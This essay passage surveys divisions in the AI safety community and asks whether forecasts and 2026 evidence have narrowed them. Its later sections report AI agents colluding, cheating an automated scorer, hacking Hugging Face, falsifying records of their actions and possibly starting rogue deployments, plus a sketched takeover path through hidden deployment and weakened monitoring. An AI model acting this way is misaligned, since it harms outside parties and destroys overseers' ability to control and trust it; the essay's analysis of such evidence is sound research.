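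In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, divides the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants responsible people to build it first, while Camp B wants nobody to race toward it. Members of both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tegmark offered the heads of all the leading American AI companies a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and none signed.

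These camps differ over what to do, but may not differ much over how likely disaster is. Someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance could join either, depending on whether he thinks governments can stop the race. The research on schism therefore applies more naturally to Tegmark's camps than to Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about how AI will develop. Two people could continue that disagreement for years without leaving any group. One reader of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that most of effective altruism's money and influence was in Camp A and for that reason no longer identified as an effective altruist, which is close to what Sani and Reicher would predict.

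### More than two positions

Many readers on LessWrong disliked being asked to pick a side. Raemon, who had defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agreed the distinction was real but feared that naming two groups would make the division more rigid. Another reader thought people who join a camp will start defending it against good arguments. Others supported Tegmark, and one said blurring the line would help people whose plans could kill everyone.

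Some readers said that their views didn't fit either camp. One wanted to push hard for global coordination while also investing in safety in case it fails, and was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand this position. Another proposed a Camp C for people who are unsure which strategy can work and support both. A critic called Camp C "fake", arguing that nearly everyone who claims to be in it actually helps the race along. They were partly talking about different things, since the proposer was describing positions that a person could hold and the critic was describing how people with money and influence behave. Camp B is itself divided between people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once somebody proves it safe. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate reply to Tegmark, called the two-camp framing counterproductive.

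Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) had already made a general argument against dividing people into two camps over AI in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Their example is the supposed war between AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased decisions and mistreated workers, and AI alignment. They accept that the two differ on important points, above all on whether AI could escape human control. But they list many other questions on which people divide differently, such as whether open-source models are dangerous and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. They add that repeated talk of two hostile camps may lead people to join one or the other. They withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had advised them because they felt the subject was sensitive.

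The lines that different writers draw do not coincide:

| Drawn by | One side | The other side | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | AI as tool | AI as agent | What advanced AI will be like |
| Koçak and colleagues | Optimists | Pessimists | Whether the speaker expects harm |
| Farrell | Accelerationists | Doomers | Whether to welcome or fear superintelligence |
| Tegmark | Race safely | Don't race | What to do about it |
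| Bristow and colleagues, as a stereotype to reject | Ethics | Alignment | Which harms deserve attention |

A safety researcher at Anthropic and a campaigner who wants a permanent ban could both see AI as an agent, and Farrell could classify both as doomers. Tegmark would still put them in opposite camps.

Some studies also assume two sides from the start. Koçak and colleagues compared only optimists with pessimists and set aside the neutral conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute left out people with middling estimates. This is a sensible way to study a disagreement, but it doesn't show how many people are in the middle. Those people may be the ones who can still carry evidence from one side to the other, as Joel did for Kira. In 2024 Bristow and colleagues knew of no comprehensive map of opinion about AI. To make one, researchers would have to ask the same large group about forecasts,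 causes, values and policy, and check whether the respondents cluster or spread out.

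## Whether evidence since 2023 has narrowed the gap

If the two sides disagree only because they lack evidence, the last few years should have brought them closer. AI has improved quickly, forecasters can now check some of their 2022 predictions, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's computers without anyone telling them to. Any of this could have changed people's minds about how fast AI will advance or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

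### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
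|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent evidence. Treated as a single result, they favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

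The experts' advantage did not carry over to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

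The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. In 2022, participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers had tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The scores for accuracy about real events give no similar reason to trust either the low estimates or the high ones.

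This is a weak test, since the accuracy scores appear to combine AI with energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Someone could forecast hydrogen prices well but AI badly. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Closer agreement about capabilities

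Superforecasters have since changed their expectations of AI more than experts have. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on the scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

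The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. But about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

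The groups also gave similar dates for AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does nearly all professional desk work better than 90% of human professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

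People who follow AI closely have also changed their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, so a change in who answered can't explain its results. During 2025, only one forecaster, Benjamin Todd, moved his expected date for AGI earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved to later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

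These reversals suggest that beliefs about the pace of AI respond to news and that not everyone in the dispute is entrenched. Kokotajlo and Lifland were well known for predicting that AGI would come soon, but they moved their forecasts later when progress seemed slower than they had expected.

### Whether estimates of catastrophe have followed

Agreement about when AGI will arrive would leave most of the disagreement about catastrophe in place, judging by what participants in the 2022 tournament said at the time. After the tournament, the organizers asked many of them how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports the medians alongside the same people's estimates of extinction from AI without that condition:

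| | No condition | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| Domain experts | 2% | 6% |

If everyone became certain that AGI was coming by 2070, the ratio of the experts' estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' would fall from about nine to six, but the difference would grow from less than 2 percentage points to 5. The superforecasters would become more worried but still consider extinction very unlikely.

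The participants in the 2023 project expected that even a major mathematical achievement by AI would make little difference to their forecasts. If an AI solved one of a short list of famous open problems by 2030, the median skeptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. The median concerned participant would put it at 20%, slightly lower than if no AI had solved one. Strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable can therefore do little to resolve the disagreement between the two sides.

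The institute asked its panel about catastrophe in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 2022 tournament had asked about a similar catastrophe without specifying how fast AI would progress:

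| Group and year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts of 2026 gave a lower estimate for 2100 than the AI experts of 2022 gave overall. The two panels consist of different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 tournament was about existential risk and may have attracted experts who took it seriously. The institute's summary gives these figures only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters' estimates have moved closer to theirs.

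The two groups were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panel members disagreed about whether such events would lead to worse ones. Some expected the first serious accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This resembles MacAskill's disagreement with MIRI over how much people can learn and fix along the way.

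Superforecasters also remained more optimistic than experts about AI overall, although they expected AGI slightly sooner. About 70% thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Someone can easily believe that AI will transform the economy within 25 years and still see no good reason to think it will kill everyone.

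Better measurements of AI's abilities may not narrow the gap much. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about how far AI would speed up its own development, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), researchers had made some progress on measuring AI's ability to do AI research, but significant disagreement remained about what the measurements imply.

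### Whether the best crux of 2023 has come true

The 2023 project's best convergent crux, the question about METR, offers a way around this problem because both sides said in advance how the answer would change their minds. The answer is yes only if METR or a similar project concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire the resources they need, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". Rosenberg and colleagues required evaluators to demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them.

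The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance of happening, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it did happen, the skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The ratio between the two medians would then shrink from 250 to 25.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators study their most capable internal models. The evaluators concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. They expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

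The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the attack in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale.

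These findings meet parts of the 2023 question:

| Ability required | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making and carrying out plans to copy themselves | METR thought agents could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments. The agents in the July attack were ones that OpenAI had launched. |
| Acquiring resources for their own operation and replication | The agents broke into a real company's systems, but mostly to get information about the scoring. |
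| Resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment | METR thought a rogue deployment would not be highly robust. Activity in July fell after many agents' runs ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. |

The July attack is stronger evidence than most laboratory tests because it was real rather than simulated. But it was a weak test of resistance to shutdown. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so it had no reason to try to stop them. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended when they did. OpenAI also excluded the agents' later break-in to its own systems from the investigation, though that break-in might reveal more about the second and third abilities.

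Neither report concludes that AI models have all three abilities, so the question still appears to be open, with four years to go. METR's evaluators have found much more of what the question describes than the median skeptic would have expected in 2023. But someone who gave it a 1% chance hasn't yet seen the result that was supposed to change their mind.

Even if the question clearly resolved as yes, skeptics might change their minds less than the figures suggest. One skeptic, under the alias James, had said in advance that a yes wouldn't worry him much, because an AI might have the abilities "only barely", it might have them without using them or harming anyone, and the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. The skeptics' planned reactions also depended on how long they thought about the question. After about ten minutes of thought, the median skeptic expected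 to move to 0.25% if an almost identical question resolved as yes. After about an hour, the figure was 1%.

### A second question from 2023

The event described in another of the 2023 questions may already have happened. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior", such as autonomous hacking. The system had to have cost at least $10 million to develop.

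According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quote an OpenAI statement that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. If the model cost enough, this seems to satisfy the wording, although the organizers would have to decide whether shutting away a prototype counts.

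This was one of the five most informative questions for the skeptics, and it shows how an event can worry both sides without bringing them together. The median skeptic had given the event a 5% chance and planned to raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 0.20% if it happened. The median concerned participant had given it a 30% chance and planned to raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 30%. If both did so, the ratio between their estimates would fall from 250 to 150, but the gap would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 30.

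The institute would have to ask the same people again to find out whether their views have changed, because people don't always predict correctly how they will respond to new evidence. In 2023, concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention to AI.

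### Opposite changes of mind

Individual researchers reported different changes in 2026. By January, Dalrymple had become much less worried about extinction. In March, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) on Windows on Theory. He wrote that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. He considered dishonesty and cheating on tasks unsolved, and rejected the idea that alignment was already good enough for AIs to take over the remaining research.

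Barak thought the most important good news was that researchers did not see "very significant scheming or collusion in models". People could therefore use some models to monitor others, even when there was too much work for humans to check. He warned that if this changed, even measuring how aligned the models were would become hard. He worried most about society. He thought governments were not preparing for AI, but he doubted that a pause was feasible or that they would use the time well.

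Four months later, the July attack provided a large example of AI agents colluding. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate it, was much more alarmed afterwards. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says she was mainly surprised by how many agents took part, how much they communicated, and how willing some were to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were trying to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed would check their method. Cotra had assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

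Cotra compared this attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent tampering with a test. By comparison, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% describes how far the agents' behavior had come, not her probability of a takeover. She thought one more jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of this within six months. They might then recruit newer models and gradually weaken the company's monitoring. One reader at first thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and doubted that the means would exist by then. Another pointed out that the six months applied only to the hidden deployment.

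Other readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much the attack shows. One said that people had predicted this kind of behavior long ago, and found it terrifying to see it happen. The same reader admitted not having predicted in detail how the agents would reason, or that it would happen in 2026. The early predictions partly answer the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that the theory behind these fears predicts nothing about systems weaker than superintelligence. The theory had led people to expect that capable AIs would deceive and gain access in pursuit of unimportant goals, but it had not predicted when this would happen.

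Another reader attributed much of the attack to the test's design. The agents had instructions to hack, and an estimated 30% to 40% of their target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Researchers know that impossible tasks encourage cheating, so the test may have made such behavior far more likely than it is in ordinary use. This is a good reason not to treat the attack as typical, but the agents were still able to organize. A company could also accidentally give its agents impossible tasks again.

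Barak's March assessment and Cotra's reaction to the attack show that both consider it important whether AIs will conceal misconduct from the people overseeing them. The July agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from humans, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim. Someone less worried could reply that an AI willing to cheat a scorer may still be unwilling to deceive its developers.

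The investigators faced a version of this question. They had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze them, including a model that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious. The investigators did not see either AI plainly lie, and they had no specific evidence that either had played the conduct down on purpose. Researchers could investigate further by planting known misconduct in such records and comparing how often models related to the culprit and models from other companies report it.
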